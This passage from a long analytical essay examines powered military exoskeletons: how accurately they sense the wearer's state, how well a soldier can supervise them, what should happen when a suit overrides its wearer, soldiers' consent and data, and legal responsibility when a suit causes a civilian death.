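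They are less adequate for deciding what to do about one soldier. If the spread is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, a chest-strap estimate of 38.5 °C is consistent with a true temperature from about 38.1 to 39.2 °C. A soldier at the bottom of that range could probably carry on, while one at the top might need to stop. In *Test and Evaluation of Heart Rate Derived Core Temperature Algorithms* (Hagen, Himmler and colleagues, 2020), 78 percent of estimates for American college football players were within 1 °F (0.56 °C) of the capsule's reading. Among players with at least 6 percent body fat, the figure was 93 percent. The method may therefore be least reliable for very lean people, including some soldiers.

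Hunt, Buller and colleagues (2019) report a test closer to military work in *Validity of a noninvasive estimation of deep body temperature*. Eight men in bomb-disposal clothing walked on a treadmill at up to 5.5 kilometres an hour and then recovered. One of the researchers worked at the US Army's institute for environmental medicine. However, eight men walking at set speeds cannot represent a patrol under fire. Fear raises the heart rate without much heating the body. In the simplified formula, if a frightened soldier's heart beat 30 times a minute too fast for ten minutes, his displayed temperature would rise by about a quarter of a degree, even if he were lying still.

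Errors of this size matter little if the suit only alerts a sergeant that a soldier may be overheating, because the sergeant can check, but they would matter a great deal if the suit stopped the soldier's legs.

Loss of consciousness is easier to detect in some ways, since an unconscious person stops responding. But stillness alone is a poor sign, because a soldier in an ambush may lie still for an hour. The suit could prompt him to squeeze a switch, like the phone prompt proposed for the naloxone injector, and the suit could alert a medic if he didn't. This wouldn't distinguish an unconscious soldier from one who was asleep or had a trapped arm, but all three might need a radio call.

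Fatigue is harder to detect. A tired soldier may walk less evenly and answer prompts more slowly, but mud, a heavy pack or a blister can have the same effects. Comparing him with his usual performance would help more than comparing him with an average soldier.

Panic and bad judgement are harder still to detect. Running uphill causes a fast heartbeat, quick breathing and sweat, just as panic does. Researchers can check an estimate of temperature against a capsule, but no instrument can measure panic directly or show the correct decision in a firefight. Engineers therefore have no reliable examples for training the software and no way to state its error rate. Judgement also depends on what the soldier knows, since a man running towards gunfire may be panicking or may have seen a wounded comrade.

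Auto-GCAS avoids this problem because it measures the aircraft's path rather than the pilot's state of mind. Suit designers would benefit from copying this approach where they can. For example, a sensor can detect the edge of a loading platform without inferring why the wearer is walking towards it.

### What a wearer can notice about the suit

A soldier can check a battery gauge before a patrol and feel a motor weaken. He may also notice a sensor fault if it makes one leg behave differently from the other. It is more confusing when the suit detects his intent wrongly, because a correctly working suit can also push at the wrong moment.

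*Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony* (Wilkenfeld, Kim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 13 men who had used an early prototype of a full-body industrial exoskeleton from Sarcos. The researchers were from Virginia Tech and two other American universities. The exoskeleton weighed 158 kilograms, had 18 powered directions of movement and could help a person lift up to 90 kilograms. Eight of the men were new to it and did five sessions of two and a half hours each. The other five were engineers with more than three months' experience of working with it.

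Sarcos built the machine to follow its wearer. Sensors at the hands, feet, torso and pelvis measured his push, and motors amplified it. Even so, one newcomer felt "pulled or shoved" in directions he did not think he had caused. In a pushing task, he had to look at his hands to check that he was still applying force. An engineer described people getting into positions they could not recover from because they hadn't recognised what the machine was doing around them. If wearers are this uncertain when the machine is working, they are unlikely to recognise a fault quickly.

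The machine's speed makes it harder to supervise. The 2025 paper *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes a person "in the loop", who takes part in the machine's operating cycle, from one "on the loop", who supervises and intervenes only when necessary. By these definitions, a soldier in a suit is in the loop when he chooses to take a step, but at best on the loop for the motor commands during that step. A controller that updates fifty times a second issues 14 commands in the 280 milliseconds he needs to react.

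The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report on military use of AI, explains why long practice may not solve this. It describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening and be able to take over. A related finding, the "lumberjack effect", is that more automation improves results while everything works but can make failures worse, because people have come to depend on it.

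A reliable suit creates this problem. If it made one dangerous error in a million steps, a soldier who takes 6,000 steps an hour and walks four hours a day would meet one about every six weeks. He would meet too few to learn what an error feels like, and between errors he would have good reason to watch the street instead of the suit.

The report adds that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or away from the centre of their vision. A suit has an advantage over a screen because its wearer will usually feel a hard shove, but only once it has begun. Better displays of what the machine is doing would not solve this, because they help only after he turns his attention to them.

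The National Academies cite studies in which periods of manual control kept people engaged and preserved their skills, and they recommend practising with unusual events in simulation. Soldiers could train on padded ground with a suit programmed to push wrongly at times. They could also march part of the way with the motors off, though the suit would then be dead weight. The National Academies conclude that keeping supervisors of very fast machines aware of events will take "new breakthroughs".

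Later work gives little reason to think that a human supervisor is enough. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that access to AI tools can make people perform much worse in safety-critical work. Experts at a later series of National Academies workshops doubted that keeping humans in the loop would prevent AI disasters, according to TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*. Neither source is about exoskeletons, but both are relevant to the assumption that a wearer will catch whatever the engineers missed.

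Tampering is the fault a wearer is least likely to recognise. Someone who altered a suit's software, sensor readings or radio messages could make it fail in ways that felt like ordinary wear and tear, or make it report that nothing was wrong. A soldier can't inspect software on patrol, so protection has to come from controlled maintenance, checks that allow only approved software to run, and physical limits that no message can change.

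### Treating the machine as a partner

Wearers in the Sarcos study often spoke of the exoskeleton as if it were another person. One compared wearing it to having "another human being on your body". Another regretted that the assigned tasks had interfered with his attempt to "bond" with it. They disagreed about whether the wearer or the machine should adapt. Some blamed themselves when a movement went wrong and tried to learn what the machine "likes", while others thought it should follow them better.

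This matters for mutual protection because a wearer who blames himself may not report a fault. Several of the men also found that the machine worked better when they relaxed, and one engineer said that fighting it made it respond less. A soldier who has learned not to resist could be slower to oppose a movement that is wrong, though the study did not test this. The study pooled the newcomers' interviews with the engineers', and some of the researchers had helped to design the machine, so it is better evidence of how people describe the experience than of how common each reaction is.

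The best-known military evidence on attachment concerns remote-controlled robots. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel. They insisted that their robots were tools, and one called them "expendable". Yet some named their robots, and an Army sergeant who talked to his while he worked called the machines "part of the family, almost". A Navy technician described feeling angry and somewhat melancholy after losing a robot, but also relieved that the bomb had not hit a person. Others saw the robot as an extension of their own hands.

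Soldiers do sometimes take risks for equipment, but such attachment may not be the reason. When Carpenter asked the sergeant whether danger to a robot had affected his decisions, he answered "yes and no." He would always rather lose a robot than a person, but each robot had its quirks, and he did not want to learn a new one. That is a practical reason to protect a machine. A team leader said that technicians sometimes had to walk out and recover a robot that had got stuck or lost its radio link. This put them at risk, but the reasons he gave were technical.

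The evidence that attachment itself causes danger is weak. *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington article by Armstrong, reports that soldiers told Carpenter their attachment to robots did not affect their performance. Carpenter was concerned that it might, but her interviews did not establish this. They do not rule it out either, because people may not know why they hesitated, or may not admit it. A stronger test would give technicians a familiar robot in some exercises and an unfamiliar one of equal value in others, then compare how readily they sent each into danger.

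Frustration was at least as prominent as affection in the interviews. Batteries died, cameras lost their signal, and one technician's robots sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find. Such failures left an Air Force sergeant with little confidence in his robot. These people monitored their machines quite well, but they did so from a distance and could usually stop and start again. A soldier inside a suit that began to turn by itself would have neither advantage. He also cannot send the suit ahead in his place, so attachment would appear differently, perhaps as a delay in abandoning a damaged suit that was slowing him down.

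### Who has the last word?

Since neither soldier nor machine can reliably catch the other's mistakes, designers have to decide in advance what happens when the two conflict or the machine fails, and every arrangement has drawbacks.

| Design | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer override | A fault that lasts long enough for him to react | He may switch off protection by accident or while confused |
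| Torque limit | Motors that overpower a fresh wearer | Too little force to carry heavy loads or catch a fall |
| Timed hand-back | A takeover that does not end | Control may return on a slope, or to someone unconscious |
| Commander's remote control | A fault when the wearer cannot act | Delay, a poor view of the scene and a radio link open to attack |
| Failing limp | Locked joints that trap the wearer | The load drops onto him |
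| Failing rigid | Sudden collapse | He cannot take cover, climb or swim |

Mueller and colleagues, 24 researchers who spent a week discussing machines that control the body, suggest a kill switch for every such system as a relatively easy first step. Its placement matters because a soldier may have both hands on a rifle or one arm pinned. It should also cut the motors' power directly, because a switch that only signals the software won't work if the software has frozen. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that crews of the automatic guns that defend warships have a similar safeguard, since they could physically disable the guns if these stopped responding to commands.

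A separate circuit could also cut the power whenever the main software stopped sending a regular signal. This would guard against frozen software, as in the pig trials. It would not help if the software kept running and sent wrong commands, so the suit would still need a torque limit.

Cutting the power raises the question of what the joints should do next. For a light hip exoskeleton, going limp is usually the better choice, because the soldier loses some help and carries a few extra kilograms. For a rigid frame that supports a heavy load, it could injure him. Suppose the frame holds up 50 kilograms while he crouches, with the weight acting 0.2 metres behind his knees. The knee motors together supply:

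50 × 9.8 × 0.2 = 98 Nm

If the frame went limp, the soldier's knees would immediately have to supply its torque as well as their own. Locked joints would keep him from collapsing but might leave him standing in the open, and his comrades would have to drag the rigid frame along with him.

A compromise is to let the joints give way slowly, as the Eve walking exoskeleton does when its power runs out. Slow lowering suits a soldier on flat ground, but it could still tip him off a ladder. He or a comrade could pull a mechanical release to get him out of the frame, but the release would have to stay closed if it caught on a door handle.

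Returning control after a takeover poses a similar problem. A fixed timer is simple and hard to defeat, but the right moment depends on what is happening. Auto-GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, and a suit could wait until its wearer had both feet down and was steady. It might also need a maximum time, in case a broken sensor never registered this. Mueller and colleagues favour gradual transitions, except in an emergency, when the user should get full control immediately. If a motor supplying 60 Nm stops abruptly, the leg may lurch, whereas reducing the torque over a second gives the muscles time to take over the work.

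Who starts these changes also matters. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system changes its own level of control, from adaptable automation, in which the person changes it. In the few studies that compare them, letting the person choose generally gave better results for performance, workload and preference. But a person may be too busy to choose, as a soldier under fire often will be. The soldier could instead set limits before a patrol and let the suit work within them, with a quick way to cancel.

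Remote control by a commander is justified in the fewest situations. It could free an unconscious soldier whose suit had locked, or shut down a faulty model across a whole platoon. But a commander watching a screen knows less about a soldier's footing than the soldier does. One of Carpenter's technicians described losing contact with her robot for two or three seconds and becoming disoriented about its position. A soldier halfway across a road may not be able to wait for the link to return, as a robot can. An enemy who broke into the link would also gain access to every suit at once.

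An army could reduce these risks by restricting the link to a few commands, such as releasing a locked joint when the soldier has not answered a prompt. The suit would reject any remote order to move the soldier's legs, and a conscious soldier could cancel the release. The army would lose some useful control in rare emergencies, but an attacker could no longer march a platoon into the open with just a stolen password.

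## Can a soldier refuse the suit or its overrides?

An army can probably order a soldier to wear a powered suit, as it already orders him to wear a helmet, but that does not entitle it to let the suit move or stop him against his will. He can reasonably authorise some overrides in advance, such as one that acts only when he has passed out. But a blanket permission signed at enlistment cannot cover the judgements he will have to make in combat. The issue is his entitlement to govern his own actions, whether or not he feels in control.

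### What a moving machine adds to an order

The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) starts from the fact that soldiers give up much of their autonomy when they enlist. Under French law, soldiers have the same rights as other citizens, but the state may restrict some of those rights. Soldiers must also obey orders and accept that they may die.

*An ethical assessment of powered exoskeletons* (Erden and Rainey, 2024) cites an estimate that soldiers carry 20 to 30 kilograms in daily training and 60 to 70 on deployment. If an exoskeleton reliably prevented injuries from such loads, an army could defend an order to wear it on the same grounds as an order to wear body armour.

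But a helmet does not control its wearer's movements. An order to advance takes effect only if the soldier carries it out. He can refuse and accept the punishment, and sometimes he must refuse, because French military rules forbid soldiers to carry out orders that break French or international law. A suit that walked him forward or raised his arm would take away his chance to refuse. If the order was to attack prisoners, he could no longer protect them by refusing.

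A suit that only stops a soldier from acting needs less justification than one that drives his limbs, because it takes away less of his control. It blocks one act but does not use his body to perform another. The difference shrinks under fire, because standing still may be the most dangerous thing he could do.

Gérard de Boisboissel, a researcher at the French military academy of Saint-Cyr, argues that the ethical stakes of exoskeletons are minor because the wearer can remove or deactivate the device at any time (*Enhancing soldiers*, symposium proceedings edited by de Boisboissel and Revue). A soldier can, for example, release the SABER back suit by pinching a switch. But this reasoning would not apply to a suit that acted before he could reach the switch, or to one that his commander had ordered him to leave on.

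### Do overrides violate autonomy or protect it?

The first objection to overrides is that the army is using a soldier's body as equipment if a motor moves his leg after he has decided to keep it still. Erden and Rainey warn that a soldier could become "a biological substrate in a military robot". *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop where officers at a British staff college objected similarly to a more extreme technology, implants that let someone manipulate a soldier's senses or thinking from a distance. They regarded these as a violation of autonomy and a serious breach of dignity. A leg motor can stop a soldier from acting on his decisions, although it does not alter his thinking.

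A soldier's agreement may not remove the objection, because refusing is hard under command. In *Enhancing soldiers*, the political scientist Jean-François Caron describes a form that US Air Force pilots sign before taking amphetamines to stay awake. The drug is voluntary and nobody may punish a pilot for declining it, but a commander may then declare him unfit for the mission. Grounding a tired pilot may be sensible, but it can also damage his career, so he has a reason to sign even if he doesn't want the drug.

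In *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022) accept that rank and peer pressure can undermine consent. But they reject the view that soldiers are as vulnerable as prisoners or children, because soldiers can understand a risk and decide to take it for a military benefit. In US military research, superiors must stay away while researchers recruit volunteers, and an independent monitor oversees the process. The paper is about experiments, mainly with devices that connect the brain to a computer. These rules don't cover a sergeant handing out suits before a patrol, so the paper's defence of consent applies to routine equipment only if an army adds similar protection.

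The case for overrides is that a dead or unconscious soldier can't make decisions. Most soldiers want to survive, and a machine that keeps one alive preserves his ability to make later choices. Moreno and colleagues report philosophical arguments that go further. One is that reducing a patient's impulsivity can increase his autonomy, and another is that an intervention without consent can still treat someone as a rational agent. Both arguments concern interventions in the brain and are controversial.

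A soldier's wish to survive best justifies an override when he has made no decision for the machine to overrule. An unconscious pilot, for example, has not chosen to hit the ground. A soldier who runs into the open to drag a comrade to cover also wants to live, but he has already weighed that against saving his comrade. If his wish to survive were enough to justify stopping him, it would also justify stopping him from going on patrol. An override therefore supports a soldier's autonomy when it serves an aim he still holds, and violates it when it replaces his ranking of his aims with the machine's.

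Caron adds that members of a unit depend on one another, so a soldier who refuses a protective drug may become a casualty whom his comrades have to carry out under fire. On this view, the army may sometimes put the group's safety above his consent. The argument is plausible for a drug that protects against nerve gas, but weaker for an override, because one that wrongly stops a soldier can also endanger his comrades. To forbid refusal on these grounds, an army would first need evidence that the override made the whole unit safer.

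### Agreeing in advance to be overridden

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call this kind of agreement a Ulysses contract. Some psychiatric patients make one by asking doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness, even if they object at the time.

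Ulysses's agreement to be restrained deserves respect because he knows what the danger is, what the crew will do and roughly when it will end. He and the crew also both want to get past the island alive. A soldier's agreement to overrides deserves similar respect only if it is about as specific.

| Situation | What the soldier might authorise | Does the agreement justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| He blacks out | The suit lowers him gently and calls a medic | Yes, if lowering him is safe there |
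| Heat makes him confused | The suit stops him until a comrade arrives | Only if it can recognise confusion reliably |
| He nears the edge of a mapped loading platform | A brief stop that he can cancel | Yes, at that platform |
| He makes a risky move in a firefight | A stop whenever the software predicts danger | No, because he may have accepted the danger |
| He is exhausted on a march | The motors keep his legs moving | No, if he agreed only to protection |

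Blackout is the easiest case because it hardly needs a Ulysses contract. The suit doesn't have to overrule an unconscious soldier's wishes, so a standing permission is enough. The soldier can also keep a cancel button without losing any protection. Suppose a suit classifies 100 wearers as unconscious, and 90 of them are. Those 90 can't press the button, so they stay protected, while the other ten can use it to stop an override they never authorised, provided the suit gives them time.

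Confusion is the harder case because the contract has to bind a soldier who is awake and objecting. A cancel button would defeat the contract's purpose, but without one, the suit would have to distinguish a confused soldier from one who has good reason to disagree. Heart-rate estimates of core temperature are too rough for this, and even an accurate temperature would not show what the soldier was thinking. A soldier might reasonably agree to let a medic overrule him when he is confused, but refuse to give software the same power.

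Combat judgement is too open-ended for such a contract. Before a patrol, neither the soldier nor the software's designers can list the occasions when he would want to run towards gunfire, so he cannot know which future decisions he is giving away.

A soldier's agreement also no longer covers how the suit is used if its purpose changes. Erden and Rainey expect "function creep", in which a flexible machine leads commanders to seek objectives that were previously impossible. A soldier who agreed to balance support might find the same motors keeping him marching after he would have stopped. Moreno and colleagues point out that a self-correcting AI can also alter how it operates, which adds risks that nobody could describe when the person agreed. An army could ask for agreement again whenever a software update changed what the suit might do to its wearer. It could not do this for a controller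 that kept learning on patrol, so soldiers would need fixed limits on what such a controller could learn to do.

Caron reports that two US advisory committees suggested warning recruits that they might have to take vaccines or medicines, and treating enlistment as acceptance of that condition. The warning is fair to recruits, but it is weak evidence that they consent to a machine the army may not buy for another ten years. By then, a soldier who objects cannot simply resign, so he should be able to withdraw his consent before any patrol, preferably by telling a medical officer outside his chain of command.

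Withdrawal would be easier if engineers separated the suit's help from its overrides. A soldier could then accept the motor that helps him carry a load and decline the lock that might stop him. F-16 pilots already have a similar choice, since they can fly with automatic ground-collision avoidance switched off.

### French, NATO and British positions

The French committee treats consent as the rule and allows justified exceptions. For example, French soldiers must accept vaccination and malaria treatment, but they may refuse drugs that keep them alert. The committee reasons that refusing slow-release caffeine does not endanger the mission, because many soldiers can do without it. In 2011, 37 percent of the air force pilots in France's Libyan operation did not take it, although they flew at night.

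By that test, an army could not justify compelling soldiers to wear a suit that merely made lifting easier, since gun crews already work without one, but it could if the suit were the only way to carry out a vital task. The committee adds that commanders who order an augmentation without consent must still tell soldiers about the risks, record that they have done so, and follow up as knowledge improves.

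It also sets limits that no order may cross, including a ban on any cognitive augmentation that would affect a soldier's free will when firing. The committee fears that a soldier who no longer felt fear, compassion or doubt might be unable to judge whether an order was lawful or an attack proportionate. The same reasoning would count against a suit that steered the soldier's aim or pressed his finger to the trigger.

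However, the opinion does not cover such a suit. The committee limited it to substances and devices that cross "the body barrier" and expressly excluded exoskeletons that need no surgery or implant. Its rules therefore cover an implanted blood-pressure sensor but not a strapped-on frame that could lock both of a soldier's legs. The boundary was a sensible way to separate equipment from changes to the soldier himself, but it is a poor measure of how much control he loses.

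NATO's 2024 strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement includes exoskeletons, which it describes as a way to help with heavy or dangerous tasks. It commits members to using enhancement technologies only with "explicit and informed consent" and requires that people keep their judgement and freedom of conscience. Read literally, this would let a soldier refuse an exoskeleton that the French committee regards as ordinary equipment. But the strategy does not specify what may happen to his job if he does, and the pilots' consent form shows why that matters.

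British guidance comes closest to addressing overrides. *What does "informed consent" mean?*, a training tool for defence AI teams, discusses soldiers who work closely with machines. It recommends the least restrictive means, which for a suit would mean trying a warning before locking. It also suggests telling recruits in general terms that augmentation is possible, but treats consent as specific to each decision. A recruit's signature would therefore show that they had been told about possible augmentation, not that they had consented to it. The tool is meant to prompt discussion and is not binding.

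Another British report, the government's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with the German armed forces, puts more emphasis on speed. According to Computer Weekly, it states that "Defence cannot wait for ethical views to change" before exploiting augmentation. The report describes powered suits as useful for military logistics but not for combat. In a depot, waiting would do little harm, because a soldier who refuses a suit can often use a forklift. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, has since sought researchers to test a bioethics framework on personnel of different ranks. Including different ranks is sensible because a colonel may overestimate how free a private feels to refuse.

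### Who sees the body's data?

A suit has to measure its wearer to help him, so it may record his stride, muscle activity, heart rate and location all day. Erden and Rainey describe research into whether nerve signals that reach a muscle but aren't needed to contract it could reveal wider activity in the nervous system. If they can, a soldier who agreed to have his thigh muscles monitored to control a motor might also be giving away data closer to a brain recording.

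Erden and Rainey think such signals are probably not personal data under the EU's data-protection law. That seems doubtful when an army issues each suit to a named soldier, because the law covers information about anyone who can be identified. But the law does not cover national security activities, so military rules may matter more.

Commanders could use the data to protect soldiers or to judge them. A sergeant who learns that a man is overheating can order him to rest. If the same record reached a promotion board, a fast heartbeat under fire might look like cowardice. That could give the soldier a reason to hide symptoms or leave the suit behind, and the army would lose the warning it wanted. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* reports that the US Air Force has already worked with a company on headphones that track attention through brain signals, and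 that another company is developing a helmet to monitor helicopter pilots' mental state.

Moreno and colleagues say researchers should tell volunteers what a device records, what else the data could reveal, who can see it and how it is protected. Soldiers issued with a suit need the same information. NATO's strategy focuses mainly on keeping biological data from adversaries, and leaves other uses to its existing policies. Erden and Rainey note that stolen location data could help an enemy target individual soldiers. But a soldier's own commander can get at the data more easily than any hacker. An army could keep the detailed record inside the suit, send the sergeant only an alert, and require a medical or accident investigation before anyone opened the rest.

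### Dependence during and after service

Soldiers can lose the freedom to refuse a suit even if no one forbids them to refuse. If an army raises the standard load from 60 to 90 kilograms because suits can carry it, a soldier without a suit can no longer do the job. Erden and Rainey describe the same risk in factories, where managers may treat an easier task as a reason for longer hours. They also note that designers often build exoskeletons around an average male body, so a woman might have to choose between a suit that hurts and losing her post. The French committee says augmentation should not, except in unusual circumstances, become a reason for longer duty or stricter standards. Armies could apply the same rule to suits.

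Being able to take a suit off is an advantage. Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025), in *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, asked 149 specialists in fields such as ethics, technology and security to rate eight randomly assembled scenarios each. The specialists were more likely to find an intervention ethical if it was reversible. Most were academics, so the survey does not show what the soldiers who would wear the suits think.

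A removable suit can still have lasting effects. Years of carrying heavier loads could damage joints that the suit did not support, and a soldier might come to rely on help that he loses at discharge. The French committee rules out any augmentation that would jeopardise a soldier's return to civilian life, such as one he could not tolerate being without. Participants in the *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* were concerned about what governments would owe such people after service. For a suit, that might mean gradually reducing assistance before discharge and providing medical checks for years afterwards. Some veterans might need to keep the device and have it repaired after the army adopts a newer model.

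## Who is responsible when the suit acts?

A soldier who had no real chance to refuse to wear a suit may still face trial for what it made him do. Criminal law would probably excuse him if the suit alone caused a fatal shot, but not if he was already taking the shot and the suit sped it up or failed to stop it. If he is excused, the blame does not automatically pass to commanders or manufacturers, because they have strong legal defences of their own. Rules on autonomous weapons would mostly not cover such a case, since a suit that moves its wearer's arm does not choose a target.

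No publicly known suit could yet cause the following accident. A soldier is guarding a checkpoint with his rifle raised when a man runs at him with a knife. The suit detects the blade and jerks the soldier's right arm out of its path. His finger tightens on the trigger, and the bullet kills a woman standing by the road. The clenched finger is realistic. The physiologist Roger Enoka (2003) described how a startle, a loss of balance or a sudden effort with the other hand can make a person squeeze a trigger without meaning to.

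### Did the soldier act?

Most crimes require a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code, a template that shaped much American state law, excludes reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and any other movement that is "not a product of the effort or determination of the actor". English law has the defence of automatism, which covers movements that the mind does not control. The usual example is a driver who swerves because a swarm of bees has attacked him.

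The table applies these rules to the checkpoint shooting and two variations on it.

| What the suit did | Was the shot a voluntary act? | What the soldier might still answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Started the movement: it jerked his arm and his finger clenched | Probably not | Resting his finger on the trigger, or wearing a suit he knew was faulty |
| Sped it up: he swung the rifle towards the attacker and fired, but the motor carried it too far | Yes, at least in part | Firing without checking who was near the attacker |
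| Failed to stop it: he mistook the woman for a second attacker, and a safety lock did not engage | Yes | An unreasonable mistake about who she was |

The defence of automatism is hardest to argue for the sped-up shot, because English courts require a total loss of control. In 1993 the Court of Appeal ruled that a lorry driver who said he had driven in a trance could not use the defence, since he had kept some control. The soldier also kept some control, because he chose to swing the rifle and fire. His better argument is that he took reasonable care and the motor caused the error. Investigators would need the suit's record of motor force and muscle activity to test this, since people can't reliably tell whether they made a movement themselves.

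When the safety lock fails, the soldier cannot claim automatism, because the failure does not make his shot involuntary. But what he had learned about the lock could affect whether his mistake was reasonable. If his instructors had told him that it recognised civilians, the fact that it did not engage would have given him some reason to think the woman was a threat.

Even when the suit starts the movement, a court can look at what the soldier did earlier. US courts-martial recognise a defence of accident only for someone who was doing a lawful act in a lawful manner. Soldiers learn to keep their finger off the trigger until they mean to fire. If a soldier broke that rule when nobody was threatening him, prosecutors could argue that his careless act came before the suit moved. If an armed man was running at him, he had good reason to have his finger on the trigger.

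### Relying on a suit with a known defect

*People v. Decina* (1956) concerned a driver who lost control of his car during an epileptic seizure and killed four children. The New York court allowed the prosecution to continue because he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive alone. A soldier who knew that his suit sometimes jerked without cause, and wore it among civilians with his weapon's safety catch off, would be in a similar position.

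But the driver could have stayed at home, whereas a soldier may have orders to wear the suit. If he reported the fault and his commander told him to carry on, most of the blame for taking the risk should move to the commander. A soldier who said nothing because he feared losing his post is harder to judge, and it would matter how the army treats people who report faults.

People higher up can also see a pattern that the wearer cannot. Suppose each suit jerks dangerously once in every 2,000 hours of use, and soldiers wear it for four hours a day. A single soldier would experience this about once in 500 days. A commander with 30 suits should expect it about every 17 days, and a manufacturer with 10,000 suits in use should expect it 20 times a day. If somebody collects the reports, the company could therefore be nearly certain that the fault will occur, even though the soldier it happens to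 might have had no way to foresee it.

The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, an army that identifies a risk and then fails to track it would find it hard to call a resulting death unforeseeable.

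### What a war crime requires

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, so a civilian's death does not by itself prove a war crime. Generally, the accused must intend the conduct and must either intend the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

The soldier whose arm the suit jerked did not intend to fire. The one whose rifle swung too far intended to hit the attacker. The one whose lock failed did intend to shoot the woman, but he believed she was an attacker, and that honest mistake means he did not intend to attack a civilian. None of them would be a war criminal on these facts. Ordinary military law could still punish carelessness, and US military law allows a conviction for negligent homicide based on simple negligence.

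A suit with a safety lock could create a more troubling case. Suppose the soldier thinks the woman may be a civilian but pulls the trigger anyway, expecting the lock to stop him if she is. He has knowingly risked her life. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* (2003) that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have read their own statute more strictly, and in *Bemba* (2009) they found that mere awareness of a risk does not satisfy its mental element. The soldier's guilt could therefore depend on which court tried him. Armies could avoid part of the problem by training soldiers to act as if the lock were not there.

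### Commander, maker and state

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by his troops if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. That rule would not apply at the checkpoint, because if the soldier committed no crime, the commander had none to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for his own conduct, such as sending out suits he knew were dangerous. The charge would normally be an offence like manslaughter or dereliction of duty, because he did not intend to harm civilians either.

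The manufacturer's liability depends on what it knew and disclosed. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter. The US Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are protected from design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that hid reports of jerking arms would lose this protection, but one that disclosed them to an army that bought the suits anyway would probably keep it.

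A court might reject the woman's family's claim without deciding who was responsible. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars suits over combatant activities in wartime.

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whether or not a court convicts anyone. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The party may owe compensation if it violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions. The state should remain responsible even though its lawyers might argue that an involuntary movement caused by the suit is not an "act" of the soldier,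 because state officials chose, tested and issued the suit.

The family would still need to show that the state broke a rule. An accidental death is not automatically a violation, but armies must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when they choose their means of attack. Sending out suits with a known fault in the arm could breach that duty. States sometimes pay without admitting liability or establishing who was at fault, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Flight 655's victims.

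### The responsibility gap

Everyone may have behaved reasonably. The soldier followed his training, the commander had no reports of faults, and the company tested the suit well, but the suit's controller had learned a response that no test revealed. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called such a situation a "responsibility gap". He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behavior. When a machine learns its own rules, its makers and users may no longer be able to do either.

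Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that responsibility cannot rest with the programmer, who cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will choose, the commander, who does not control its choices, or the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. He thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

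Philosophers have answered him in several ways. Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued that responsibility can be shared among everyone who shaped what the machine could do, with commanders bearing a large part because they decide where to use it. This works well if several people were slightly careless, but it gives no grounds for blame if nobody was. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggested that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance. That would guarantee that somebody answers for the death, but agreeing to take blame does not make a person blameworthy. The arrangement might still be useful if it made the officer more cautious about approving the suit.

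Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) questioned whether every responsibility gap is a moral problem. Engineers cannot build a bridge with no chance of collapse, so society decides how much risk to tolerate and holds people responsible for meeting that standard. If a bridge meets it and still fails, there may be nobody to blame. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed making states financially liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

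For the checkpoint shooting, the bridge comparison is more convincing than Sparrow's argument. He was concerned with machines that choose whom to kill, whereas the suit only moved an arm. The death resembles one caused by a rifle that fires when dropped. But the bridge comparison depends on somebody having set a tolerable failure rate and checked the suit against it. It also assumes that the people at risk benefit, and a bystander at a foreign checkpoint benefits much less from the suit than its wearer does. That is a good reason to compensate the victim's family without requiring them to prove fault.

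### The nearest human takes the blame

An innocent person may get blamed before anyone notices a gap in responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

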